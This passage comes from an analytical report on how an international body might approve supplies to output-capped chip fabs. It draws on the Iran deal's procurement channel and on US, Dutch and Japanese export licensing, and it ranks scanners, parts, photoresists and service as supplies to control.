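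Russia protested in June 2019 that the United States was threatening exporters who "act in full conformity with a Security Council decision". It called for "special security mechanisms" to cancel out the effect of the sanctions and gave the working group a plan. In its 2020 and 2025 reports, the Joint Commission said only that participants had been discussing "practical measures" for the channel's stability since January 2019. It did not announce any protection for exporters.

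Applications dropped soon after. States submitted 37 proposals in the first 29 months and 15 in the next 36, a fall too large to put down to chance. The half-yearly count fell from 13 to five and then to two by June 2019, but Iran began to abandon its nuclear limits only in July 2019. In late 2018, IAEA inspectors were still confirming that Iran kept to its centrifuge and enrichment limits. Iranian breaches therefore cannot explain the first part of the decline, and American sanctions are the obvious candidate.

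After that the causes are harder to tell apart. The UN Security Council counted no proposals in the second half of 2019 but four in the first half of 2020. The *Tenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Kridelka, 2020) lists three more in the second half of 2020, for a total of 51. Some exporters evidently still thought the trade worth the risk. The final halt came in 2021, at about the time Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether. From then on, a European government that approved a sale would have been helping a state it was publicly accusing of breaking the deal.

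The exempt nuclear projects offer a rough comparison. In 2019 the United States exposed several of them to its sanctions: any expansion of Bushehr beyond the existing reactor, the exchange of enriched for natural uranium, and the conversion work at Fordow. In May 2020 it added the rebuilding of the Arak reactor, but it extended the waiver for Bushehr's existing unit by 90 days. The trade that the United States tolerated continued. The Council received five notices of supplies to light-water reactors in the second half of 2020, seven in the next half-year and four in the second half of 2024. It received none for Fordow or Arak in those periods, although Iran's return to enriching uranium at Fordow would have ended the isotope project there in any case.

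An approval under a fab agreement would therefore be of little use if a government outside the agreement could penalise the supplier for acting on it. The danger is greatest when toolmakers cannot do without that country's market, currency or technology. Its government could then stop supplies by credibly threatening the toolmakers, even without a seat on the approval body.

### Why so few states applied

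The channel had been little used even before the United States left, so American sanctions cannot be the whole explanation.

The channel's slow start partly explains the low number of proposals. Officials from several governments and organisations told Albright and Stricker about serious difficulties in setting up the procedure, some of which remained in 2017. The Joint Commission did not settle how to treat temporary exports until September 2016, eight months after the channel opened. States submitted only six proposals in the first year but ten in the first five months of 2017, which is consistent with exporters and officials learning the system. These early problems cannot explain why the numbers fell later.

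Ignorance of the rules is another possible explanation. The Washington Institute suspected that many firms had never heard of the channel or did not know what it required, especially in countries with weak export controls. Albright and Stricker worried that some governments would not recognise listed items. The UN's website on the resolution had more than 250,000 page views by December 2017, when the channel had received 24 proposals, but the page views do not show who was reading. In June 2018, Iran's ambassador asked the UN to make exporters more aware of their duties. The Washington Institute thought this brazen, because Iran could have refused listed goods that arrived without approval. During the negotiations, Iran had insisted that the exporting state should be responsible for applying.

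Banks may have mattered more than either. The Washington Institute argued that they were reluctant to handle any Iranian business, and even more reluctant to finance goods with a possible nuclear use. A Council approval did not oblige a bank to process the payment. Albright and Stricker proposed notifying financial institutions and regulators of every approval and rejection, mainly to make banks suspicious of unapproved deals. The notices might also have reassured banks about approved deals. France, Germany and the United Kingdom later created a special payment company for trade with Iran, but it had only just begun to process transactions by June 2020.

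Iran may have needed few listed goods, a possibility neither critique addresses. Many ordinary machine tools and pumps fell outside the dual-use list, the nuclear programme was tightly limited, and supplies to Bushehr were exempt. These facts make low demand plausible, but proving it would require figures on how many listed goods Iranian industry sought or bought each year, which the UN's reports on the channel don't include.

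Some buyers also bypassed the channel, and governments reported a few such cases in 2018. According to the Washington Institute, Iranian firms struggled to win over foreign banks and suppliers even during sanctions relief, so they kept their old smuggling networks, which gave banks and suppliers another reason to stay away. Bypassing the channel would lower the number of proposals without lowering Iran's purchases, which makes it the most worrying of the explanations. The number of proposals does not show how common it was.

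Caution among banks and exporters fits the pattern best, because it would keep the numbers low from the start and push them lower in 2018, when the penalties became heavier. Low demand and smuggling could both explain steadily low numbers, but neither explains the drop in 2018, unless smuggling increased at the same time. There was probably more than one cause. Low demand, at least, would be unlikely at a capped fab.

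### Confidence-building and its critics

The participants regarded the channel as a qualified success. In the United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025), they call it a "transparency and confidence-building instrument" that made trade possible while keeping it consistent with the deal. Cardi took the 16 proposals of mid-2017 as a sign of growing confidence among states. All of them had reasons to speak well of the channel, since the participants were defending the whole deal and a facilitator's job included promoting the channel's use.

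Albright and Stricker called the channel potentially valuable but doubted that it could monitor Iran's imports effectively. They wanted several more weeks for each review. The Washington Institute considered the channel worth preserving but said that it placed few real constraints on Iran, and that money and intelligence should go into catching purchases made outside it.

The average of 50 days gives some support to the complaint about time, since reviewers seem to have used most of the period they had. But officials often take as long as a deadline allows, so a longer period might only have produced slower answers. The number of proposals is weak evidence of whether governments had confidence in the channel. A government that saw few worrying applications might trust the channel, or it might distrust it because it believed the worrying purchases were happening elsewhere. The transparency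 was among governments, and the facilitators' reports don't show outsiders what Iran bought after 2017, who sold it, or why the Council refused five sales.

The working group had held 99 meetings by late May 2025, the last five within a half-year in which it had no proposals to review. The Joint Commission above it did not meet at all in the second half of 2024. Continuing the working group's meetings had some value, because an exporter who did apply would have found a functioning procedure, but the fact that a body meets is not evidence that it controls anything.

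### Snapback and the disputed end

Under resolution 2231, a participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that another participant was significantly failing to meet its commitments. The earlier UN sanctions on Iran would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, but none could use its veto to stop their return.

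The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution named it as a participant, which gave it the right to use the procedure regardless of what it had done since. Most of the Council's members replied that a state that had left the deal could not use this right, as Kridelka recounts. The Council's president took no action, and the Secretary-General declined to proceed while the matter was uncertain. The United States still declared the old sanctions back in force that September, and withdrew the claim in February 2021, after a change of president. For those five months, exporters had to deal with a major power that believed the channel no longer had a legal basis.

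France, Germany and the United Kingdom were in a stronger position because they had never left the deal. Talks with Iran had broken off in June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought for twelve days and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Diplomacy resumed in August without success, and on 28 August the three governments sent the Council their notice. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the Council had not adopted a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The UN Secretariat then told member states that the old resolutions applied again.

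China, Russia and Iran rejected this, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and so could not invoke the procedure. Russia added that the participants had never agreed to activate the deal's dispute procedure, which was supposed to come first. The Europeans answered that they had activated it in January 2020 and that the coordinator had confirmed this at the time.

The two sides also disagree about what law now applies, according to a report by the Secretary-General that the UN Security Council published in December 2025. In the European view, snapback restored six earlier resolutions, including the old restrictions on nuclear trade. China, Russia and Iran hold that snapback never took effect and that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, leaving no UN restrictions on this trade. The procurement channel is over in either view. It received no proposals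 in its last months, though the Council received six further notices of exempt nuclear activities.

The disagreement over snapback was unresolved in mid-December 2025. A machine-tool maker in a country that accepts snapback faces UN sanctions on a sale that its competitor in China may regard as free of any UN control. While the channel operated, both would have applied to the same body under the same rules, but neither side's reading of the law provides for such a shared process now.

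## How governments already license supplies to chip fabs

National governments routinely decide what a chip fab may buy, though no international body has ever done so. American, Dutch and Japanese firms make most of the machines and many of the chemicals that an advanced fab needs, and all three governments have required licences for supplies to particular foreign fabs. The American licences for South Korean and Taiwanese plants in China come closest to what a cap would need, because the stated policy is to let those plants keep running but not expand.

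In each case the supplier's government decides alone. Under the procurement channel, by contrast, Iran voted on its own imports and learned who had objected to them. Neither the Chinese government nor the companies that own fabs in China have a vote on supplies to those fabs. They can only lobby, retaliate or look for another supplier.

### A standing permission for foreign-owned fabs

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to require licences for American chipmaking equipment bound for advanced fabs in China. The rules were aimed at China's own chip industry, but they also applied to foreign companies' plants there. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, has plants in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC of Taiwan makes processors in Nanjing that are several generations behind its best.

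The department waived the requirement for Samsung and SK Hynix that same month and gave them a more lasting exemption in 2023 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The 2023 exemption named their plants as validated end-users, a status that dates from 2007. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) explains that this status lets suppliers send specified American goods to specified sites of a named company without a licence. The goods vary by company and may include machines, software and technical knowledge.

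A committee of officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides which companies qualify. Under the export regulations, it considers whether a company does only civilian work, has obeyed US export rules and will accept visits by US officials. The committee must be unanimous to add a company, but a majority can remove one. It is supposed to decide within 30 days after all the agencies receive a complete application.

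This mainly tests whether the buyer can be trusted, which suits a government worried about military diversion. It would do little to enforce a cap on output, because a fab could be wholly civilian, have a clean compliance record and still use its imports to make twice as many chips as the agreement allowed.

### The change of policy in 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced on 29 August 2025 that it was ending the exemption. Its rule, published four days later, removed three names from the list, effective 31 December: the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Dalian plant, which was still listed under its former owner, Intel. The rule did not mention TSMC, but the company said the US government had told it that its Nanjing plant would lose the status on that date too.

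In its press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified ending the exemption by calling it a "Biden-era loophole" and saying that it put American companies at a disadvantage, because no US-owned fab in China had it. The bureau intended to license whatever the foreign owners needed to operate their existing fabs, but said it "does not intend to grant licenses to expand capacity or upgrade technology".

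The stated policy was therefore to let the fabs keep operating but not grow. This was only a statement of intent. The published rule deletes the three names and contains no test for judging an application, so officials could relax or tighten the policy without amending any regulation. The bureau also did not define an upgrade, so it is unclear whether the term covers replacing a worn-out etching machine with a faster model, which is often the only kind the manufacturer still sells.

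The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year from the plants of two companies. It estimated the added paperwork at 495 hours, or just under half an hour per application, which covers completing the form but not the engineering work behind it or the officials' review. By comparison, states sent only 52 proposals through the Iran deal's procurement channel in almost ten years.

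### Annual licences

The large number of applications seems to have been largely avoidable. At the end of December 2025, the US government granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, and on 1 January TSMC announced that it had one for its Nanjing plant. TSMC said its suppliers would not have to apply individually. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes these licences as allowing suppliers to ship limited quantities of certain equipment and technology to the plants.

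An annual licence that sets quantities is a sensible compromise for a fab. The old status let suppliers send any amount of an eligible item, so it could not enforce a cap, while a licence for every shipment would give officials too many applications for small parts such as valves and seals. But an annual licence requires the fab to forecast its needs. A fab that runs at a steady rate can predict its chemical use quite well, but not which pumps will fail during the year. It must either ask for generous margins, which could become a stockpile, or seek a second approval when something breaks.

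Timing is another weakness. The companies had 120 days to obtain new licences before their exemption ended, and news of the replacements came only in the last days. For ordinary applications, a 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to reach a decision or pass the case to the president, not counting time spent waiting for further information. An annual licence also creates a deadline every winter. On 4 November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating the 2027 licence for equipment to maintain its Dalian fab.

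### How firmly Washington refused expansion

SK Hynix also asked for more than upkeep at Dalian. It wanted American machines to fill empty clean-room space there, as well as tools for more advanced flash memory. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, argued that the extra income would help pay for two plants in Marcy, New York, at a cost of about $45 billion.

Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The department helped the company refine several drafts of its applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, still maintained that American tools should not expand or upgrade production in China. Commerce neither granted nor formally refused the licence. The Treasury, which would have had to waive separate limits on investment in China, preferred to wait for Commerce.

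In December Solidigm gave up its option on the land in New York. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026) relays the news from Reuters. It appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing that American controls backfire. Solidigm said only that it was considering sites around the world, so the stalled licence may not have been its only reason.

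Kessler's position on expansion had held despite a very large inducement, at least until then. But the episode was as much a negotiation over investment as a review of machines, and Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would happen without the White House's consent. In Iran's procurement channel, a participant that did not respond within 30 working days had in effect approved the sale, whereas Commerce could stop the expansion by never answering. If Solidigm's applications were still in draft, the 90-day period may not even have begun.

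*Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix were raising their spending on equipment in China through 2027 to improve existing flash-memory lines. In October 2026 Samsung confirmed to Reuters that it was modernising its plant and said it was working closely with Washington, according to *Reuters* (2026), Kommersant's Russian summary of the agency's story. Both companies still needed annual licences for American machines, which limited how far they could refit.

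These upgrades are hard to reconcile with the policy of August 2025. Washington may have quietly permitted some of them, the companies may have used tools from elsewhere, or both sides may have counted the work as ordinary replacement. The difference between replacement and upgrading matters because a flash memory line refitted to stack more layers of cells produces more memory from the same number of wafers.

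### Dutch licences for ASML

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export one EUV scanner to a Chinese customer. Under American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never delivered the machine, as Reuters reported in January 2020. Later controls cover immersion DUV scanners, which ASML sold to China in large numbers. Since 1 September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and newer immersion models outside the European Union. A year later the government extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

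The minister for foreign trade is responsible for these decisions, and a customs office handles the applications. In a letter to parliament in March 2023, then-minister Liesje Schreinemacher gave three aims for the controls: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as advanced weapons, to avoid strategic dependence on others, and to preserve the Netherlands' technological lead. The Iran deal's rules did not include the third aim, so the Procurement Working Group was not supposed to reject a machine tool because it might make Iranian industry too competitive.

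Dutch administrative law normally gives an authority eight weeks to decide on an application, though it can tell the applicant that it needs longer. Those eight weeks are close to the 50 calendar days that proposals for Iran took on average. The Dutch government can also revoke a licence after granting it. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two models of its immersion lithography machines, which affected a small number of customers in China.

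Two governments claimed control over exports of the older scanners. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to some of those bound for advanced Chinese fabs, on the ground that they contained American parts. When the Dutch added these models to their list in September 2024, ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. This spared it from applying twice for the same machine and returned the decision to the country where the machine was built. In December 2024, when Washington widened its controls on foreign-made chip equipment, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had comparable controls.

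Servicing installed machines was more contentious, because a ban on new sales alone leaves existing capacity intact. The Dutch controls also cover some spare parts and software updates. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's licences for servicing machines in China lapse at the end of the year. Press reports in February 2025 described an informal understanding between the Dutch and American governments to limit this servicing.

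Such an understanding can be useful to diplomats, who may be able to agree in private on something they could not defend in parliament. But it is a poor basis for running a fab, because an operator cannot plan repairs around a limit it has never read. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an engineer stayed at home because a licence had expired, an official had telephoned or ASML was being cautious. The procurement channel was slow, but suppliers could at least look up whether a repair visit needed approval.

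### Japan's controls on materials for South Korea

On 4 July 2019 Japan stopped letting its exporters use bulk licences for three materials going to South Korea. A bulk licence had let a company ship repeatedly for up to three years, but after the change it had to apply for a licence for each contract. The materials were hydrogen fluoride (which fabs use to etch and clean wafers), fluorinated polyimide (a film for displays) and certain photoresists. The photoresist control mainly affected resists for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which Samsung had just begun to use, and did not cover the older kinds that fabs used in far greater volume.

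Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry made the decisions, and formally it had to be satisfied about the end use. It justified the change by citing "inappropriate" incidents in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods and a loss of trust between the two governments. South Korea saw the change as retaliation for an October 2018 ruling by its Supreme Court, which had ordered a Japanese company to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the war. Japan denied this but never published enough detail about the incidents for others to judge.

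Applicants could expect to wait up to about 90 days. The first approval came after 35 days, on 8 August, for photoresist reportedly bound for Samsung. But the ministry did not approve a shipment of liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November, more than four months after the controls began and about a week before South Korea was due to leave an intelligence-sharing pact with Japan. The timing suggests that diplomacy somewhat influenced the pace, though the ministry may simply have been waiting for documents.

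Japanese customs recorded no exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019, but no major Korean chipmaker announced that it had halted production for lack of materials. The companies had some stock, the most widely used photoresists were still available, and the first approvals arrived before the shortage became acute. Still, their executives spent the summer flying to Japan and elsewhere in search of supplies. A longer refusal to license EUV photoresist could have done much more damage, because there were few other sources.

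South Korean firms then began reducing their dependence on Japan. Soulbrain expanded its production of very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began making hydrogen fluoride gas. Samsung reportedly bought EUV photoresist from a Belgian plant partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. Japan's licensing did not cover the plant's sales because the photoresist was not exported from Japan. The Iran deal's rules would have been harder to avoid this way because they bound Belgium as well as Japan.

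By 2022 Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen from about 42 per cent to about 8 per cent, according to the Korea International Trade Association. Japan's share of photoresist imports fell only from about 93 per cent to 77. Hydrogen fluoride is a simple chemical that is difficult to purify, whereas photoresists have complex recipes that their makers protect and adjust with each customer over months of trials. A threat to withhold photoresist would therefore be effective for longer, but using it would still give customers a reason to reduce their dependence on the supplier.

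Japan relaxed the photoresist control in December 2019 by again allowing exporters to use a form of bulk licence for customers with whom they had an established trade. It lifted the special controls on all three materials in March 2023, and South Korea withdrew a complaint to the World Trade Organization. After a period of requiring separate applications from suppliers, both Japan and the United States settled on standing or annual permission for known buyers.

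### The MATCH Act

Some members of the US Congress want to replace much of this case-by-case licensing with a ban. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, the ban would cover chipmaking machines and components that officials determine no "country of concern" (China and a few others) produces in sufficient volume and of comparable quality. Volume is sufficient if it would meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand, and quality is comparable if chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use the local tool as the market leader's.

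The list would have to include every immersion DUV scanner and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. Suppliers would need a licence to send any listed machine to a country of concern, and the policy would be to refuse these licences. A further ban would stop suppliers from sending any goods under American jurisdiction, even unlisted ones, to advanced fabs owned by Chinese companies or to any facility of five named firms. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) lists the five as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

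The ban also covers service, which the bill defines broadly to include repairs, calibration, training, software updates and advice on adjusting a process, whether provided at the fab or from abroad. For Chinese-owned advanced fabs, the bill would therefore end the distinction between upkeep and growth that Commerce drew for the Korean plants. Without repairs to their existing scanners, these fabs would gradually lose capacity rather than hold it steady.

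Existing plants in China owned by companies based elsewhere would be exempt from the countrywide ban. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could therefore keep receiving equipment there, but would still need any licences Commerce already required. The exemption would not cover new plants, and an existing plant would lose it if the owner sold it to a Chinese company.

Allied countries that make such equipment would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. It could claim jurisdiction over a Dutch scanner if the machine contained any American content, or even a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that if ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron kept servicing machines despite the controls, the United States could fine them, seize assets or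 cut them off from American technology.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was making verifiable progress. Both versions of the bill acknowledge that Chinese firms could use the delay to stockpile equipment. The versions differ slightly. The Senate's would require officials to certify that diplomacy had failed before applying controls to an ally's companies, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would expire after five years.

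In a statement published by Senate Democrats, the sponsors make two main arguments. They say that controls on named companies are easy to evade through front companies, and that American rules are stricter than those of allies, which "puts American companies last". The first argument is a good one for scanners, because a countrywide control still applies when a buyer changes its name, and officials do not have to trace ownership. The argument is weaker for a known fab whose location every supplier can identify.

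The second argument is partly commercial, and so are some of the objections. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to nine billion dollars in sales are at risk. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had complained in September 2024 that earlier American restrictions were becoming more economically motivated. The sponsors' remark about American companies gives his complaint some support, although a rule can protect both security and a domestic industry.

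The Dutch government had itself required export licences for ASML's newer immersion scanners for three years, and it objects above all to losing the decision to the United States. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the US bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could stop ASML from doing any business in China. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on such controls through consultation.

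The bill had momentum in early December 2026 but had not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it on 22 April, with sponsors from both parties, and Congress later tied it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-export measures for the defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. But IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. Sjoerdsma was on the way to Washington to argue against it.

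Even if this bill fails, a later one could let the United States punish ASML for a repair that the Dutch government had licensed, just as the United States could punish exporters for sales to Iran that the Security Council had approved. An agreement on capped fabs would therefore need a promise in American law to honour approvals made under the agreement.

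## Choosing which tools, parts, materials and services need approval

For Iran, the Security Council could use two control lists that the Nuclear Suppliers Group already maintained. A fab agreement would need a new list. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute controls chipmaking equipment but leaves the full list to an annex that nobody has written. A capped fab could grow by buying items the annex omits, but too long a list would take up officials' time with applications for parts such as pumps and gaskets.

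A supply is most worth controlling if few companies can provide it, a fab needs it continually, it is hard to store and officials can easily identify it. If there are few suppliers, a handful of governments can enforce a refusal. Continual need gives the approval body influence over a fab that is already running, and the operator cannot escape that influence by stockpiling a supply that spoils. Customs officers need to be able to identify the supply because it could otherwise cross a border under another name.

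### Lithography scanners

A scanner's optics and precision limit how fine a pattern a fab can print, and the number of scanners limits how many wafers it can process. ASML builds all EUV scanners and accounts for about 90 per cent of immersion DUV shipments, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Nikon of Japan makes most of the other immersion machines. An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, so it is hard to hide or mistake for something else.

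ASML sold 44 EUV scanners and 129 immersion scanners in 2024. An approval body could examine all 173 sales, although that is more than three times the number of proposals the Iran channel received in almost ten years.

A well-maintained scanner can run for twenty years or more, so refusing a fab a new one would stop it from growing but would not reduce what it already makes. Owners can also sell their scanners, so an agreement would have to cover second-hand machines and transfers between plants of the same company, as well as sales by the manufacturer.

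The main substitute for an EUV scanner is an immersion scanner used several times on the same layer. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a Chinese fab working this way needs 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. China is also trying to build its own EUV scanners. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype, which had not yet produced working chips.

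A few large chipmakers buy nearly all EUV scanners, but some of them, such as SK Hynix and Micron, use the scanners to make memory. If an agreement capped only processor fabs, a sizeable share of EUV sales would go to fabs it didn't cover. The share would be larger for immersion scanners, which fabs use to make many ordinary chips.

### Spare parts and subsystems

A scanner's main subsystems are its light source, its optics and the stages that move the wafer and the patterned plate under the light. Very few companies make each one. ASML's American subsidiary Cymer develops the EUV light source, which depends on a laser from the German company Trumpf. Carl Zeiss, also German, is the only supplier of projection optics for ASML's scanners. ASML designs the stages itself and buys many of their modules from Dutch and German firms. There is slightly more choice for older machines, because the Japanese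 company Gigaphoton competes with Cymer in DUV light sources.

How long a fab can do without these goods varies greatly by part. The mirror that collects light in an EUV source may last from several months to about a year, depending on how hard the fab runs the machine. The discharge chamber in a DUV laser also needs regular replacement. The projection optics and stages normally last for most of the scanner's life, so an order for a complete set is a warning sign that the buyer may be assembling another machine, although it may instead have had an accident.

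Most parts keep well in sealed packaging, which makes them easier to stockpile than chemicals. A fab with several scanners can also take parts from one to keep the others running. Its output falls gradually as a result, and a determined operator might accept that for years.

Large modules have serial numbers that a supplier can trace. Valves, sensors and circuit boards are much harder to trace, and many fit machines in both capped and uncapped fabs. An uncapped fab could order two laser chambers a year instead of one and pass the extra one to a capped fab. The list should therefore name complete subsystems and the few parts that both wear out and have a single maker, and leave the thousands of other parts to a general rule.

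### Photoresists

By most industry estimates, Japanese companies hold about 90% of the world photoresist market and an even larger share of EUV photoresist. The leading firms are JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm. The photoresist market is less concentrated than the scanner market, but one government, Japan's, has jurisdiction over most of the suppliers.

A fab uses photoresist every hour it runs. Manufacturers typically guarantee the chemical for six months to a year in cold storage, so even a fab that stockpiled it could not count on much more than a year's supply. Most would run out sooner, because they normally keep much smaller stocks.

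A fab needs months of trials before it can switch to another maker, and South Korea's experience after 2019 suggests that switching remains difficult for years. Some alternatives are appearing outside Japan. The American toolmaker Lam Research sells equipment that deposits a dry photoresist from vapour.

Photoresist's weakness as a controlled good is that it is easy to conceal. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, exposes twenty layers on each with EUV, and uses two millilitres of photoresist per coating. It would need 400 litres a month, or about a hundred four-litre bottles. These would fit in a small refrigerated van, and a customs officer could not tell them from bottles of an older photoresist without a laboratory test. A smuggler would still have to keep them cold and unopened, because slight contamination would spoil the wafers.

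EUV photoresist has almost no use outside EUV fabs and research centres, but makers of car chips, display drivers and memory also buy immersion photoresist. Requiring approval for every bottle of immersion photoresist would affect hundreds of plants that no agreement caps.

Khan (2021) recommended in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the United States and its allies deny China both photoresists and photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Photomasks are less useful than photoresists for enforcing a cap. A mask survives many thousands of exposures, and a fab needs new ones mainly for new designs, so withholding them would hinder new products more than limit output. The largest chipmakers also make many of their own masks.

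### Engineers, calibration and software

Scanners also need engineers and software to stay accurate. In 2024, about 6.5 billion of ASML's 28.3 billion euros in revenue came from servicing and upgrading installed machines.

The American Enterprise Institute, citing the Center for a New American Security, reports that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. It adds that ASML often does this work on site in China. A scanner that misses a visit may drift out of adjustment slowly and produce more faulty chips, or it may fail the next day. No published trial shows how long a modern fab could keep its scanners accurate without the manufacturer's help.

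In October 2022, American rules led several toolmakers to withdraw staff from the Chinese memory company YMTC, which stayed in production. Dutch and Japanese firms could still send engineers who were not American, so this is only a partial test of whether a fab can run without toolmakers' help. EUV machines would probably be harder to maintain without that help, because fewer people outside ASML have worked on them.

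A fab cannot stockpile visits from engineers, but it can reduce its need for them by training its own staff, hiring former ASML employees and keeping copies of software. The American Enterprise Institute cites reports that Chinese engineers developed their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines. A control on service would therefore weaken as the fab's staff learned to do the work themselves.

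Service is fairly easy to identify when an engineer has to travel, because there is a contract, a visa and an entry in the fab's visitor log. Remote help is less visible, since an ASML specialist can advise a capped fab by video call and may help an uncapped customer an hour later. The list would have to cover advice and software sent from abroad, as the Iran deal did by controlling services related to the "use" of a listed item.

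### Ranking the four classes

| Supply | Few suppliers | Continual need | Hard to store | Easy to identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV and immersion scanners | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Main subsystems and wearing parts | Yes | Some parts | No | Large modules only |
| EUV photoresist | Yes, mostly in one country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Service on EUV scanners | Yes | Yes | Mostly | On-site visits only |

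By these criteria, service on EUV scanners comes first, with EUV photoresist a close second, followed by the parts that wear out and then new scanners. The top two could easily be reversed. Photoresist is better to control if a fab's own engineers can keep its scanners accurate for several years, but service is better to control if smugglers can deliver a few hundred litres of photoresist a month.

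Parts that wear out might also deserve a higher ranking, because service depends on them. An ASML engineer can do little about a fouled mirror without a replacement, and a fab with plenty of spare mirrors still needs someone to install and align them. Controlling either parts or service therefore gives some control over the other.

Scanners belong on the list despite their low rank. They score poorly only on continual need and difficulty of storage, which determine how quickly a refusal would affect a running fab. But the main purpose of a cap is to prevent growth, and scanners matter most for that because a fab cannot expose more wafers than its scanners allow, however much photoresist it has and however good its engineers are.

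### Two lists and a catch-all

The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains how it separates its two lists in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The trigger list includes items "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. The dual-use list includes only goods that are "significant" and "controllable". The trigger list gives illustrative examples with notes on interpreting them, while the dual-use list is definitive and has narrow technical entries.

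A similar division would suit fabs. A leading-edge list would cover goods designed for the finest patterns, and suppliers would need approval to sell them to any buyer. A general list would cover goods that many fabs use, and suppliers would need approval only if the goods were going to a capped fab. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, both nuclear lists applied only to supplies for Iran. Leading-edge goods need the broader rule because a capped fab could otherwise obtain them through an uncapped one.

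| Class | Approval for every sale | Approval only for a capped fab |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | EUV, and immersion DUV above a set precision | Other DUV scanners |
| Subsystems and parts | Complete light sources, optics and stages for those scanners; EUV collector mirrors | DUV laser chambers and other named wearing parts |
| Photoresists | EUV | Immersion DUV |
| Service | Work on EUV scanners | Work on all other lithography tools |

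The leading-edge list should describe goods by what they do, with examples, so that it covers new models automatically. For example, an entry that covered only liquid photoresist would miss Lam's dry version. The general list should be definitive, because thousands of ordinary suppliers will have to check their products against it and most have no lawyers who specialise in chips.

The "controllable" test is a good reason to keep many necessary goods off both lists. A fab cannot run without silicon wafers, cleaning acids and vacuum pumps, but licensing them would create a lot of paperwork and give little control. So many companies sell them that, after a refusal, the operator would just go to another seller.

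Under a catch-all rule, a government would also have to seek approval for an unlisted good or service if it had reason to believe that a capped fab would use it to exceed its limit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a similar rule in 2004 for unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Governments would sometimes disagree about what counted as a reason, as they could over an unlisted pump for Iran. But capped fabs' addresses would be public, so a supplier would usually know when the rule might apply.

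Supplying countries could share these lists without giving up their own licensing. According to the IAEA's document, the Nuclear Suppliers Group does not decide licence applications collectively. Its 48 member governments apply the common lists through their national laws. The Security Council added a collective decision only for Iran.

### Immersion scanners sold for older chips

Immersion scanners are the hardest goods to classify. Fabs bought them to make chips for cars, televisions and phones, but SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, also used them to make the 7 nm chips it sold in 2022, without any EUV machines.

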